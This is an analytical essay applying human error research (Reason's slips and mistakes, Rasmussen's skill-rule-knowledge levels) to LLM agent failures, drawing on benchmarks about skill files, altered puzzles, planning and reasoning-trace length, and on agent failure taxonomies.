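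Only two of the 125 came from applying a file to a task outside its scope. In 86, a file on the right topic led the agent to get a required element wrong, leave one out or, in four cases, run out of budget before it finished. In another 24, the agent put its work in the wrong place, often because it followed a software package's usual layout instead of the path the task specified. The other 13 involved mismatched software environments. Dong and colleagues write that in many cases the agent treated a file's defaults, examples or templates as task requirements.

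One task required a program that answers questions from a set of documents, with adjustable settings for how it splits the documents, how many passages it retrieves and which model it uses. The skill file's example showed only the splitting and retrieval settings. The agent built those two and left out the model setting. In Reason's terms, the example was a good rule, and the explicit request for a model setting was a countersign that the agent did not act on.

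Dong and colleagues do not use Reason's categories, and their root causes do not match them exactly. They label 36 failures as omissions of a required element. Some of these could be lapses, if the agent planned to include the element but lost track of it while following the file. An investigator would need to check whether the element appeared in the agent's plan. These rules were also probably not strong in Reason's sense. An agent may be using a skill file for the first time, with no record of past success, so the file's influence more likely comes from being detailed, on topic and in the prompt.

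The counts describe what goes wrong when a skill file does harm, but not how often files do harm. The evidence for blaming the skill file is also weaker for 87 of the failures, where the run that passed used a different skill file instead of none. The better file may have supplied something the agent lacked, so the failure may owe as much to the agent as to the file used in the failed run.

### Missing rules filled in from memory

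A model may also apply a familiar rule that nobody gave it. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the complete rules of 35 games in a formal logical language and asked them to work out what would happen. A program that executes the rules exactly supplied the correct answers. The models answered in text and had no tools, so they were not agents, but the task isolates whether a model follows the rules it is given.

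The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the next position without any error in 95.6% of cases when given a position and a move. One of its mistakes involved a trading game called *farmers*. The written rules didn't say that a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any different commodity held before, though common sense would suggest it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out positions as if the rules included this. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the omission.

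So the model could detect the gap but filled it without comment when its job was to apply the rules. This fits the idea that a rule-based mistake involves knowledge that the actor has but does not use. However, the question about mistakes was leading, and may have prompted a search that the model had no reason to make earlier. One could also defend the correction as what a helpful assistant should do, since the author of the rules probably did forget something, but that defence would be stronger if the models had mentioned the change.

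The models made a similar error in small versions of checkers. The game description lists black and white squares at the start, but no rule carries the white squares forward, so under a strict reading they disappear after the first move. The models often kept them, as a person picturing a real board would.

### Altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers can create a first exception deliberately by changing a detail of a problem that models know well, so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the days add up without a trick.

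With extended reasoning switched off, nine models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they invented a trick the question did not need. The researchers also tested memory by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is close to a direct demonstration of a strong-but-wrong rule, because the same familiarity helps in the usual case and hurts in the exception. Fascendini and colleagues relate the result to the argument in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2024) that language models fall back on the tasks most frequent in their training data.

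The 100 people in the study showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the people had no stored answer to misapply. The result therefore doesn't show that people resist strong rules better than models do. A fairer comparison would test people who already know the original riddles.

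Models with extended reasoning also misapply familiar solutions. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without extended reasoning on 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the well-known version.

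A model might fail such a problem because it overlooked the change, or because it noticed the change and used the familiar solution anyway. To distinguish these cases, Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the early part of each answer reflected the changed condition. They then calculated accuracy using only the answers that passed this check. The table gives the puzzle results for four models, in percent.

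| Model | Recognised the change, reasoning off / on | Correct when recognised, reasoning off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84 / 96 | 74 / 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86 / 97 | 74 / 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89 / 80 | 80 / 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 / 94 | 70 / 69 |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B recognised the change almost every time but answered correctly in fewer than half of those attempts. This is more serious than missing a countersign, because the model detected the cue and then reasoned its way to dismissing it. It often attributed the change to a typing error, which has some basis because people do misquote famous puzzles. Jang and colleagues tested three hints that told Qwen3-32B to follow the problem as written or that the problem contained no errors. The hints raised its accuracy on altered competition problems only from 33% to between 38% and 45%, compared with 75% on the original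 problems.

The size of the effect varies considerably between models. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and among the newer models Fascendini and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least on altered riddles. But general ability does not guarantee resistance. *MedEinst* (2026) tested medical diagnosis on cases where subtle evidence pointed away from the obvious disease, and found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most accurate models on ordinary cases but fell into the trap at a rate of 60.9%, well above the rate for some less capable models.

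Some researchers select problems that models fail, which is a good way to collect examples of the error but inflates the error rate in such tests. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructed its puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the original solution to an altered puzzle, and to change the puzzle again if the models didn't. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which also made known puzzles as trivial as possible, reports that the best of 11 models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions. Such a drop shows that strong-but-wrong answers occur, but not how often an agent would meet such a trap in ordinary work.

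### Reasoning from a wrong picture

When no rule applies, a person has to think the problem through, and Reason traced knowledge-based mistakes to several weaknesses in how people do this. Their mental model of the system may be incomplete. They may attend to what is noticeable and overlook what matters. Once they have settled on an explanation, they tend to look for evidence that supports it (confirmation bias). They are also usually too confident that their plan is right.

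The guest with the copper kettle could have shown all of these. Her model of stoves did not include induction. She focused on the cold surface and ignored what the kettle was made of. If she had noticed that the kitchen clock was dark, she might have taken it as proof of a power cut, even though the fridge was still running. She set off for the fuse box without trying a light switch.

Recent evidence shows similar weaknesses in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 spatial puzzles, such as moving a sofa around a corner, in which the player sees the result of each action. People solved 94.1% of them, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%. The researchers labelled 380 failures by the three strongest models and attributed 57.1% to misreading the screen. None of the failures came from an inability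 to click in the intended place, so these agents were mostly doing what they intended, but based on a wrong reading of the screen.

Ding and colleagues could read the full reasoning behind 293 failures by three open-weight models. They traced each failure to one decisive wrong belief, which appeared within the first two steps in 68% of cases. In 74% of the failures, the model then described details that were not on the screen but seemed to support its existing belief. This resembles confirmation bias, although people with that bias usually select real evidence rather than invent it. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, and a researcher who checked 50 of them agreed with 92%.

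### Plans checked against formal rules

A wrong mental model is easier to detect when someone has written down the correct one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) describes 50 planning tasks in ordinary language and pairs each with a hidden formal model, which determines whether each action is possible, whether the plan reaches the goal, and whether any plan could reach it. The tasks include classics, such as stacking blocks, and new problems, such as finding hospital beds for patients when every transfer or discharge leaves a dirty bed behind.

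The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0, all older models without extended reasoning. In one condition, the model read the full description and wrote a complete plan. In the other, it worked as an agent, with some tools for inspecting the current state and others for changing it. An action whose preconditions did not hold, such as assigning work to a server with no free capacity, ended the attempt.

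The best configuration solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a plan in advance, while the best agent solved 40%. The environment cannot have caused this gap, because an agent could always request the whole description, work out a complete plan and carry it out one action at a time within the limit on tool calls.

About two-thirds of the agents' attempts at solvable tasks ended when the agent tried an impossible action. The instructions advised the agents to query the state when they were unsure, but they queried it before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the attempts that included any action, they never queried it. Adding a second call to the same model to criticise each proposed action did not help, probably because the critic had the same history and could not inspect anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed too confidently to actions based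 on beliefs they had rarely checked.

On that explanation, the failures are mostly knowledge-based mistakes that combine an incomplete picture of the situation with overconfidence. But the study measured only the models' actions and deliberately ignored their written reasoning. Its verdicts on the actions are therefore very reliable, but they don't show what the agents believed. For example, an agent might move a patient into a bed that another patient has just left. This would be a knowledge-based mistake if the agent never understood that the bed would be dirty, but a lapse if it had noted the dirty bed earlier and lost track of it.

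Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible. In one, the researchers had removed the only truck in a package's destination city. The models and agents identified a task as impossible in just 32 of 360 attempts, and more than half of the detections made without tools came from a single task. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. A person would need knowledge-based reasoning to see that no plan can work. The models' failure could still be partly rule-based, if nearly every request in their training had a solution and they had learned to attempt a solution to any task.

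Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for plans in 400 unsolvable cases and counted how often they refused. The next table gives the refusal rates for three models, in percent.

| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Necessary tool removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 |
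| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 32 in 360, because the tasks differ and the models only had to write a plan. But they suggest that models detect a contradiction in a request more readily than missing information. Nothing in the text signals that information is missing, so a model has to work out what the plan needs and then check whether the request includes it.

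### A wrong diagnosis in a spreadsheet library

One failure that Dong and colleagues describe can be read as a misdiagnosis throughout, although they classify it as a mismatch between software environments. The agent had to add a report-generating module to openpyxl, a Python library that reads and writes Excel files. The project folder contained an old copy of the library, and an automatic check would import the new module from that copy and use it to produce a valid spreadsheet.

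The old copy did not work with the installed version of Python because one file imported `Mapping` from `collections`, where it is no longer available in newer versions. In the comparison run, the agent found that line, changed `collections` to `collections.abc`, and passed the check.

In the run that failed, the agent noticed the same incompatibility but diagnosed it differently. It wrote that the old version of openpyxl was incompatible, which was true, and that it would "install a modern version". It wrongly believed that the library's age was the problem to solve, when the task required this particular copy to work.

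The agent then acted on its diagnosis without any slip. It installed the current version of openpyxl from the internet, moved to a temporary folder, and removed the project folder from Python's library search path. It tested its work against the new installation. The faulty line was still in the project's own copy, so the official check failed as soon as it tried to import the module.

The step that removed the project folder is the most revealing part of the trajectory, because the agent would have had no reason to write it unless it knew that Python might otherwise load the old copy. So it knew that its module worked only when the project it belonged to was out of the way, which should have made it doubt the fix. It treated the folder as an obstacle to testing and did not ask whether the check would remove the folder too.

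The kind of mistake is harder to determine. Installing a newer version of a library that is too old is among the most common remedies in programming, and it is usually right. The agent may have misapplied this rule, which would make the error a rule-based mistake and the path named in the task the countersign. But it may also have reasoned from an incomplete model of its situation that left out which copy the check would load. The few lines of the trajectory that Dong and colleagues print fit both readings.

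### When pattern matching looks like reasoning

The difficulty is general, because a model that has matched a problem to a familiar one can still write out reasons for its answer. A simple question became a popular example in 2026. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 100 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, since the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that recommend walking and give numbered reasons. The models may have reasoned from an incomplete picture of what washing a car involves, as the written reasons suggest, or they may have applied the sound rule that short trips are better on foot.

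Varying the features that would trigger a familiar rule, while keeping the real problem the same, is a good way to tell whether a model is misapplying that rule. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) did this by varying the distance in a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, so a model that reasoned from this requirement should always recommend driving. At 100 metres, six of seven models recommended walking, and those six switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Hiding the distance also moved every model towards driving.

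This is good evidence that the distance was triggering a rule, but the need to bring the car also affected the models' answers. At any given distance, they leaned less towards walking for the car wash than for a comparable trip to a coffee shop. Over short distances, though, the rule outweighed that need. Reason's idea of competing rules describes this better than a strict choice between matching and reasoning.

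The other kind of evidence is whether the model needed new knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question under several conditions, 20 times each. With no further instructions, the model was never right. It was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, but only 30% of the time when given facts about the car, including where it was parked. The model evidently knew that a car has to be at the car wash, and it used that knowledge once it had stated the goal. The experiment is small and covers only one model, but like the distance test, it suggests a rule-based mistake.

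Researchers can also change the names in a problem without changing its structure. Świechowski and colleagues replaced the meaningful words in their game descriptions and asked models for the position after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right in 73.4% of cases with the original words, 64.3% with random strings and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 38.9% with the original words to 1.4% with dictionary words. Gemini was evidently largely applying the written rules, with some help from the words' meanings, while GPT-OSS depended on the words much more. Strange names also make a description harder to follow, so a drop after renaming is not conclusive by itself. But random strings are at least as strange as dictionary words and lowered accuracy less, which suggests that misleading associations were part of the problem.

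Long reasoning does not rule out matching either. In 66% of the failures for which Ding and colleagues had full reasoning, the model based its decision on an assumption about how puzzles of that type usually work, which nothing on the screen supported. This was more common in the longest traces (85%) than in the shortest (41%). Harder puzzles may produce both longer traces and more guessing, so length may not be the cause. Even so, an investigator who took a long trace as a sign of knowledge-based reasoning would have misclassified many of these failures.

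Similar variations could settle the openpyxl case. One would keep the faulty line but give the library an invented name, so that there is no modern version to install. If the agent then found and repaired the line, this would show that it could diagnose the fault and that the familiar remedy had displaced the diagnosis. Another would keep the original name and tell the agent which copy the check will load. If the agent then repaired the project's copy, its original mistake probably came from an incomplete model of the check. If it installed the new version anyway, that would be strong evidence of a strong-but-wrong rule. Each variation would need many runs, because the same agent may act differently from one run to the next.

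## Whether agents work at separate skill, rule and knowledge levels

Calling an agent's error rule-based or knowledge-based assumes that the agent has more than one way of working. It may have only one, and then the levels describe only its tasks. For example, someone may call filling in a web form skill-based only because web forms are common, which doesn't show how the agent fills them in.

In people, the levels describe how someone does a task, so an experienced driver and a learner can work at different levels on the same road. Rasmussen compared his levels to the psychologist Paul Fitts's three phases of learning, which begin with conscious thought and end with automatic performance. Evidence for levels in an agent would therefore have to show that it works in different ways, not just on different tasks.

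Five features separate the levels in people, and each may have a counterpart in agents. The pairings below are interpretations, because Rasmussen wrote about people.

| Feature | In people | Candidate in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Repetition turns a task into a routine | How common the task is in the training data |
| Attention | Routines need little, reasoning needs a lot | Whether the model writes a reasoning trace before it acts |
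| Stating the rule | People can report their rules but not their skills | Whether the model can state a rule that its actions follow |
| Information | Signals, signs or symbols | Whether the model reacts to a text or uses it to predict something new |
| Switching upward | People reason when familiar solutions run out | Whether the model reasons more about unfamiliar problems |

### Practice and training data

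*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) provides direct evidence that the frequency of a task in training changes what a model learns. Researchers inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the training text at controlled rates. Models represented a task's features better when the task was more frequent and when the model was larger.

Rarity can appear to have a very large effect on performance. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones, which are deliberately strange and used by almost nobody. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but their best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, even with full documentation in the prompt. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 684,596 projects are tagged Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, the most common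 of the five, and 11 for Shakespeare.

But lack of practice can't explain the whole gap, because these languages are also designed to be hard to write. The scores also don't closely follow how rare each language is. Models did better in Befunge-98 (86 projects) than in Brainfuck, and they solved a few problems in Shakespeare but none in Whitespace (125 projects).

A fairer comparison uses common and rare tasks that require the same steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on five such pairs. In one pair, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word, the common task, and 99.9% when using the second letter, the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare task. It also used more tokens to decode a message with letters shifted 12 places in the alphabet than one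 with the more common shift of 13.

This is the closest match to human practice, since familiarity reduced the work without changing the result, but it appeared in only two of the five pairs. Unlike a person, an agent doesn't become more practised at a job by doing it, because its model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, although its prompt may contain useful notes.

### Reasoning traces and attention

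Some models now decide whether to write a reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to reason and how much, and can reason between tool calls. It almost always reasons at the default effort setting, but skips reasoning on simple tasks at the lowest. A single trajectory can therefore contain steps with and without a trace.

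The weak point in this analogy is that human attention is limited. A practised routine frees attention for something else, so the guest could pour milk while chatting to her host. An agent that skips a reasoning trace saves time and money but doesn't gain spare attention for a second task. Models with reasoning switched on also usually use a lot of it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that in the median run, reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the cost. A trace is therefore more like deliberate thought than attention.

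### Stating the rule

Under Smith's test for people, anyone who cannot explain how they do something is doing it by skill. The test is of little use with language models because they can produce an explanation for almost anything, including an action that researchers induced by altering the model's activations.

People's explanations are unreliable too, so it would be unfair to require perfectly accurate ones from a model. A more useful test would be to ask the agent for its rule in advance, then give it cases where the rule and its usual habit lead to different actions. If it follows the rule, there is some reason to think the rule guides its actions. In the poker study, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have failed on the hands where it restated its rule for raising and then did something more cautious.

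### Signals, signs and symbols

Skill-based performance in Rasmussen's sense is sensory and motor, and it relies on tracking signals. A coding agent reads text in separate turns and has no such signals to track, so strictly speaking it has no skill-based level. We can still use the term by analogy for output that a model produces fluently, such as a correctly formatted tool call, but this drops part of the original definition.

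The difference between signs and symbols applies better to agents, because it depends on how information is used. Only symbols allow a person to create new rules or predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. An agent that restarts the database whenever it reads "connection refused" is using the message as a sign. It uses the message as a symbol when it works out what else would fail if the port were wrong, and then checks for those failures.

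### Automation with and without a knowledge level

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, applied Rasmussen's levels to machines and found a use for only two of them. They placed sensors and continuous controllers, such as autopilots, at the skill-based level, and logic that triggers an action under set conditions at the rule-based level. They left knowledge-based control to the people who use or design the system.

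Their main example is MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that was involved in two fatal crashes. It was meant to lower the nose when the aircraft was close to a stall. It acted when a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. In the crashes, the sensor gave a high reading from the start of the flight, although the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally. A person who saw that reading and understood how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor was faulty, but MCAS only checked whether its conditions were met.

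van Paassen and colleagues also describe what a knowledge-based machine would have to do. It would keep a model of the world and update it with new information, compare the state of the world with its goals, and plan by predicting the effects of possible actions. They judged that even advanced self-driving systems showed no sign of this, and that artificial intelligence was not really aware of its context or goals.

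Some agents now do everything on that list, at least in games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested agents on games whose rules and objectives they had to discover by playing. In one version, the agent wrote a program that represented its theory of the game. It then replayed its past moves in that program and compared the predictions with what had happened. If they differed, it knew to revise the theory. With a recent model, an agent that kept its theory only as text also completed all the public games.

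This fits van Paassen and colleagues' own description of knowledge-based performance, whether or not the agent is aware of anything. Their conclusion still holds for MCAS and similar software, their main subject. They could also reply that a game is a closed system, like a lift that stops only at certain floors, while street traffic is open to events that designers cannot list. Success in a closed system doesn't show that an agent can safely take over knowledge-based control in an open one.

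### Whether models reason more about unfamiliar problems

An agent may be able to reason from a model of the situation but fail to do so at the right moment. In Reason's account, people turn to this kind of reasoning when their familiar solutions fail. The most obvious measure of this shift in a language model is the length of its reasoning trace.

Traces generally become longer as problems get harder. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, found that token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty in essentially every model. Trace length also tracks how long people take. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared two open-weight models with people on six reasoning tasks. Within each task, the correlation between trace length and human response time ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive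 reasoning* (2026) found this relationship on questions that ask for the best explanation of some facts. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general match between trace length and human response time.

These studies mostly measure difficulty, and a difficult problem can still be familiar. Long multiplication, for example, is laborious even for people who know the procedure. The o1 results are better evidence because the rare tasks required the same steps as the common ones. These results suggest that models sometimes reason more about unfamiliar problems, but they cover only one model, released in 2024.

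Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, varied familiarity more directly and got a less encouraging result. They trained a small model on 500,000 mazes from one generator and the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve them. On new mazes from the same generator, the length of the model's trace roughly followed the length of the algorithm's search. On mazes from a different generator, the relationship disappeared. The model found a valid route on only five of 100 empty grids, where the route needs no search around walls. It sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens on these grids.

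The traces on unfamiliar mazes fluctuated in length, so this model did not reliably produce longer traces for unfamiliar problems. It was trained to imitate a search procedure, without the training on correct answers that commercial reasoning models receive, so those models may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that trace length can match difficulty on familiar problems even when the model does not adjust it to difficulty in general.

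Models also behave differently from people when an attempt is going badly. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed attempts at visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule and applies it to a grid. Models wrote longer traces on the puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, probably because some of them gave up early. Models' traces were longer when they failed. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this comparison of failed and successful traces is between different models. One of the two other tasks in the study gave a less clear result.

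However, models may persist less when problems are harder. On a set of hard mathematics problems in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), failed runs by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. The average for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 31,300 to 19,900. The models changed strategy more often per thousand tokens as the problems got harder, which suggests that they were abandoning each line of reasoning sooner. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a similar decline in token use in older models as puzzles approached the size at which the models stopped solving any.

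Length is a crude measure, because a switch of level should also change the kind of thinking. There is some evidence that it does. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that proposing hypotheses made up a larger share of a trace on harder mathematics problems. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which looked at agents playing unfamiliar games, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of committing to it. The Three Mile Island crew behaved similarly when they kept looking for the right procedure and none existed.

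Coding agents sometimes avoid unfamiliar work by changing their method. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* used four of the same esoteric languages to test agents that could edit files and run code. The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code they needed instead of writing it directly. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), GPT-5.4 at a very high effort setting solved 99.7% of the problems, while Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. In Rasmussen's terms, the successful agents needed knowledge-level reasoning to understand the strange language, but they used it to turn most of the job into familiar programming.

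### Pressure and lack of knowledge in agents

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) applied a different part of human error research to agents. They matched twelve common causes of human error with similar causes of agent error, but did not test the matches. Fatigue, for example, corresponds to a task that requires more context than the agent can process, and distraction to text in the prompt that leads the agent to neglect its policies. Two of their other analogies, pressure and lack of knowledge, can be compared with experiments.

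Pressure here means putting time ahead of reflection or accuracy. If a low effort setting works like pressure, it should shorten an agent's reasoning and make it less accurate. In the two models that Hu and Wang studied, it did very little of either. On arithmetic, average trace length was almost the same at the low and high settings. Hu and Wang concluded that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training has already determined how much the model reasons about each problem. A model that rarely reaches this limit is not under pressure from it.

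With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, however, all four of Rodionov's agents scored higher at higher effort settings, so the analogy holds for only some models. It also leaves out the worker's knowledge of the deadline, which can make a person rush even when there is enough time. A closer test would tell the agent about a deadline and keep its effort setting fixed.

Bellay and colleagues describe lack of knowledge mainly as missing or outdated reference information, which documentation should fix. Supplying documentation did not fix the problem in the esoteric languages, and adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. Lack of knowledge is a broader cause in humans, since someone who has read a driving manual still can't drive. The agents that wrote Python generators suggest that a model can know enough about a language to produce correct programs indirectly without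 being able to write them fluently. This fits the difference between knowledge and skill quite well, though those agents could also run and debug their programs, which may account for much of the improvement.

### One mechanism or several levels

The strongest argument against separate levels is that a model produces its reasoning traces and its tool calls by the same process, and does less of it when it answers without a trace. On this view, models do well on tasks that resemble their training data and worse as the resemblance weakens, but they never switch from one kind of control to another. "Skill", "rule" and "knowledge" would then only describe how familiar a task is to the model.

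Some of the evidence fits this view. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, trace length tracked maze difficulty only when the mazes resembled the training data. o1 also still depended on familiar text, despite its reasoning. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to decode messages, it was 92% accurate when the correct answer was very probable English text and 47% accurate when the answer was very improbable. Models without reasoning training show the same tendency.

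The reply is that Rasmussen's levels are functional descriptions of what a person uses to control an action, such as a stored rule or a mental model, and not of the underlying machinery. The same machinery can therefore produce two distinct levels, just as it can produce both a plan and an action. Rasmussen wanted a framework that did not depend on the system used to implement it. I think this answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't prove that agents have levels. Rasmussen also required the framework to match people's processing limits and characteristic errors, so anyone who argues that agents have levels has to show that the levels predict something about agents' errors.

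If agents have only one mechanism, errors should become more frequent as tasks become less familiar, but familiarity should make no difference between equally hard tasks. If they have separate levels, the kind of error should also change as tasks become less familiar, and removing the trace should do much more harm on an unfamiliar task than on a familiar one with the same steps.

Results from two studies are consistent with the second view but don't establish it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, models without reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models on the simplest puzzles, and worse on moderately complex ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of a reasoning trace mattered mainly on questions that a model could solve some of the time. Both studies sorted problems by difficulty, and a model that already gets nearly everything right has little to gain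 from reasoning, whether or not it has separate levels.

McCoy and colleagues' paired tasks come closer to a proper test. The five older models, which lacked o1's reasoning training, did much better on the common version of at least some pairs, whereas o1 did about equally well on both versions. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped most where practice was missing, as the levels predict. But o1 also differed from the older models in other ways, and it did better on the common version once the sorting task was made harder. Testing a single model with and without reasoning would remove the other differences between models, provided that the tasks were hard enough to keep scores on both versions below 100%.

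## How recorded agent failures sort into slips and mistakes

Researchers have labelled thousands of failures in real trajectories, mostly to help developers debug their agents. If agents err as people do, these collections should contain recognisable slips, lapses and mistakes. But the main failure taxonomies don't use Reason's categories, so sorting the counts requires deciding where each label fits in his scheme.

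### What each taxonomy counts

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. The researchers recorded agents answering research questions and fixing software bugs, and four annotators marked every error they could find. The 148 recorded runs contained 841 errors, an average of 5.7 each. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of them, or 42%. This share is probably inflated, because the researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on how much it could print, to provoke errors.

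MAST (2025) is a taxonomy of failures in teams of cooperating agents, and later researchers often compare their own taxonomies with it. Its 14 labels fall into three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work or to stop at the right time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MAST dataset has 1,600 entries, labelled by a combination of people and automated tools.

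AgentErrorTaxonomy, by Zhu and colleagues, sorts errors by the part of the agent that fails: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, from ulab-uiuc, describes the dataset behind it, which contains 200 failed trajectories that experts annotated. Half come from a simulated household, and the rest come from online shopping and general assistant tasks.

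In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 trajectories from seven models, far more than the other groups. They use three broad categories: action–plan failures, monitoring failures and failures to evaluate the outcome. The last two resemble the two checks that people make on their routines in GEMS.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from public discussions and code changes on GitHub into 65 types. On GitHub, the most common types were faults in external tools or services (26.3%) and the agent's misuse of a tool (14.9%). In the research papers, each of these made up only 2.8%, and the most common types were misinterpreted input (8.6%) and planning failures (8.1%). Li and colleagues warn that these shares reflect what gets reported in each place. Developers can report an error message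 they see, but an agent's poor decision may not produce one.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come closest to distinguishing slips from mistakes. They gave each of 170 failed trajectories one label, for the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. Annotators choose between two of the nine labels by asking whether the plan was correct. They use one label if the plan was correct but the agent failed to follow it or its instructions, and the other if the agent misread the user's goal and made the wrong plan.

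### Matching the labels to human categories

The table matches labels from these six taxonomies to the nearest category of human error. The matches are interpretations, and the last column gives a reason each could be wrong.

| Taxonomy | Label | Nearest human category | What could change the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | Formatting error | Slip | The agent may not have known the format |
| TRAIL | Tool selection error | Rule-based mistake | The agent may have named a different tool in its trace |
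| TRAIL | Context handling failure | Lapse | The text may have exceeded the context window |
| TRAIL | Incorrect problem identification | Knowledge-based mistake | The agent may have matched the task to a familiar one |
| MAST | Loss of conversation history | Lapse | The harness may have removed the history |
| MAST | Step repetition | Lapse | The agent may have repeated the step deliberately |
| AgentErrorTaxonomy | Retrieval failure in memory | Lapse | The information may never have been stored |
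| AgentErrorTaxonomy | Parameter error | Slip | The agent may have misunderstood the tool |
| AgentErrorTaxonomy | Constraint ignorance | Rule-based mistake | The agent may have noted the constraint and lost it |
| TRACE | Action–plan failure | Slip or mistake | Depends on whether the plan was adequate |
| TRACE | Monitoring failure | None | A missed check can let any type of error through |
| Li and colleagues | Plan–execution mismatch | Slip or lapse | The agent may have changed its plan |
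| Li and colleagues | Planning failure | Either kind of mistake | The plan may have lost a step the agent knew about |
| AgentRx | Instruction or plan adherence failure | Slip, lapse or violation | The agent may have failed to apply a rule it knew |
| AgentRx | Intent–plan misalignment | Either kind of mistake | The user's request may have been ambiguous |
| AgentRx | Misinterpretation of tool output | Knowledge-based mistake | Norman might have called it a slip |

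Very few recorded failures carry a label that separates planning from execution. In Li and colleagues' data, plan–execution mismatches and planning failures together account for 69 of 1,593 records, or 4%.

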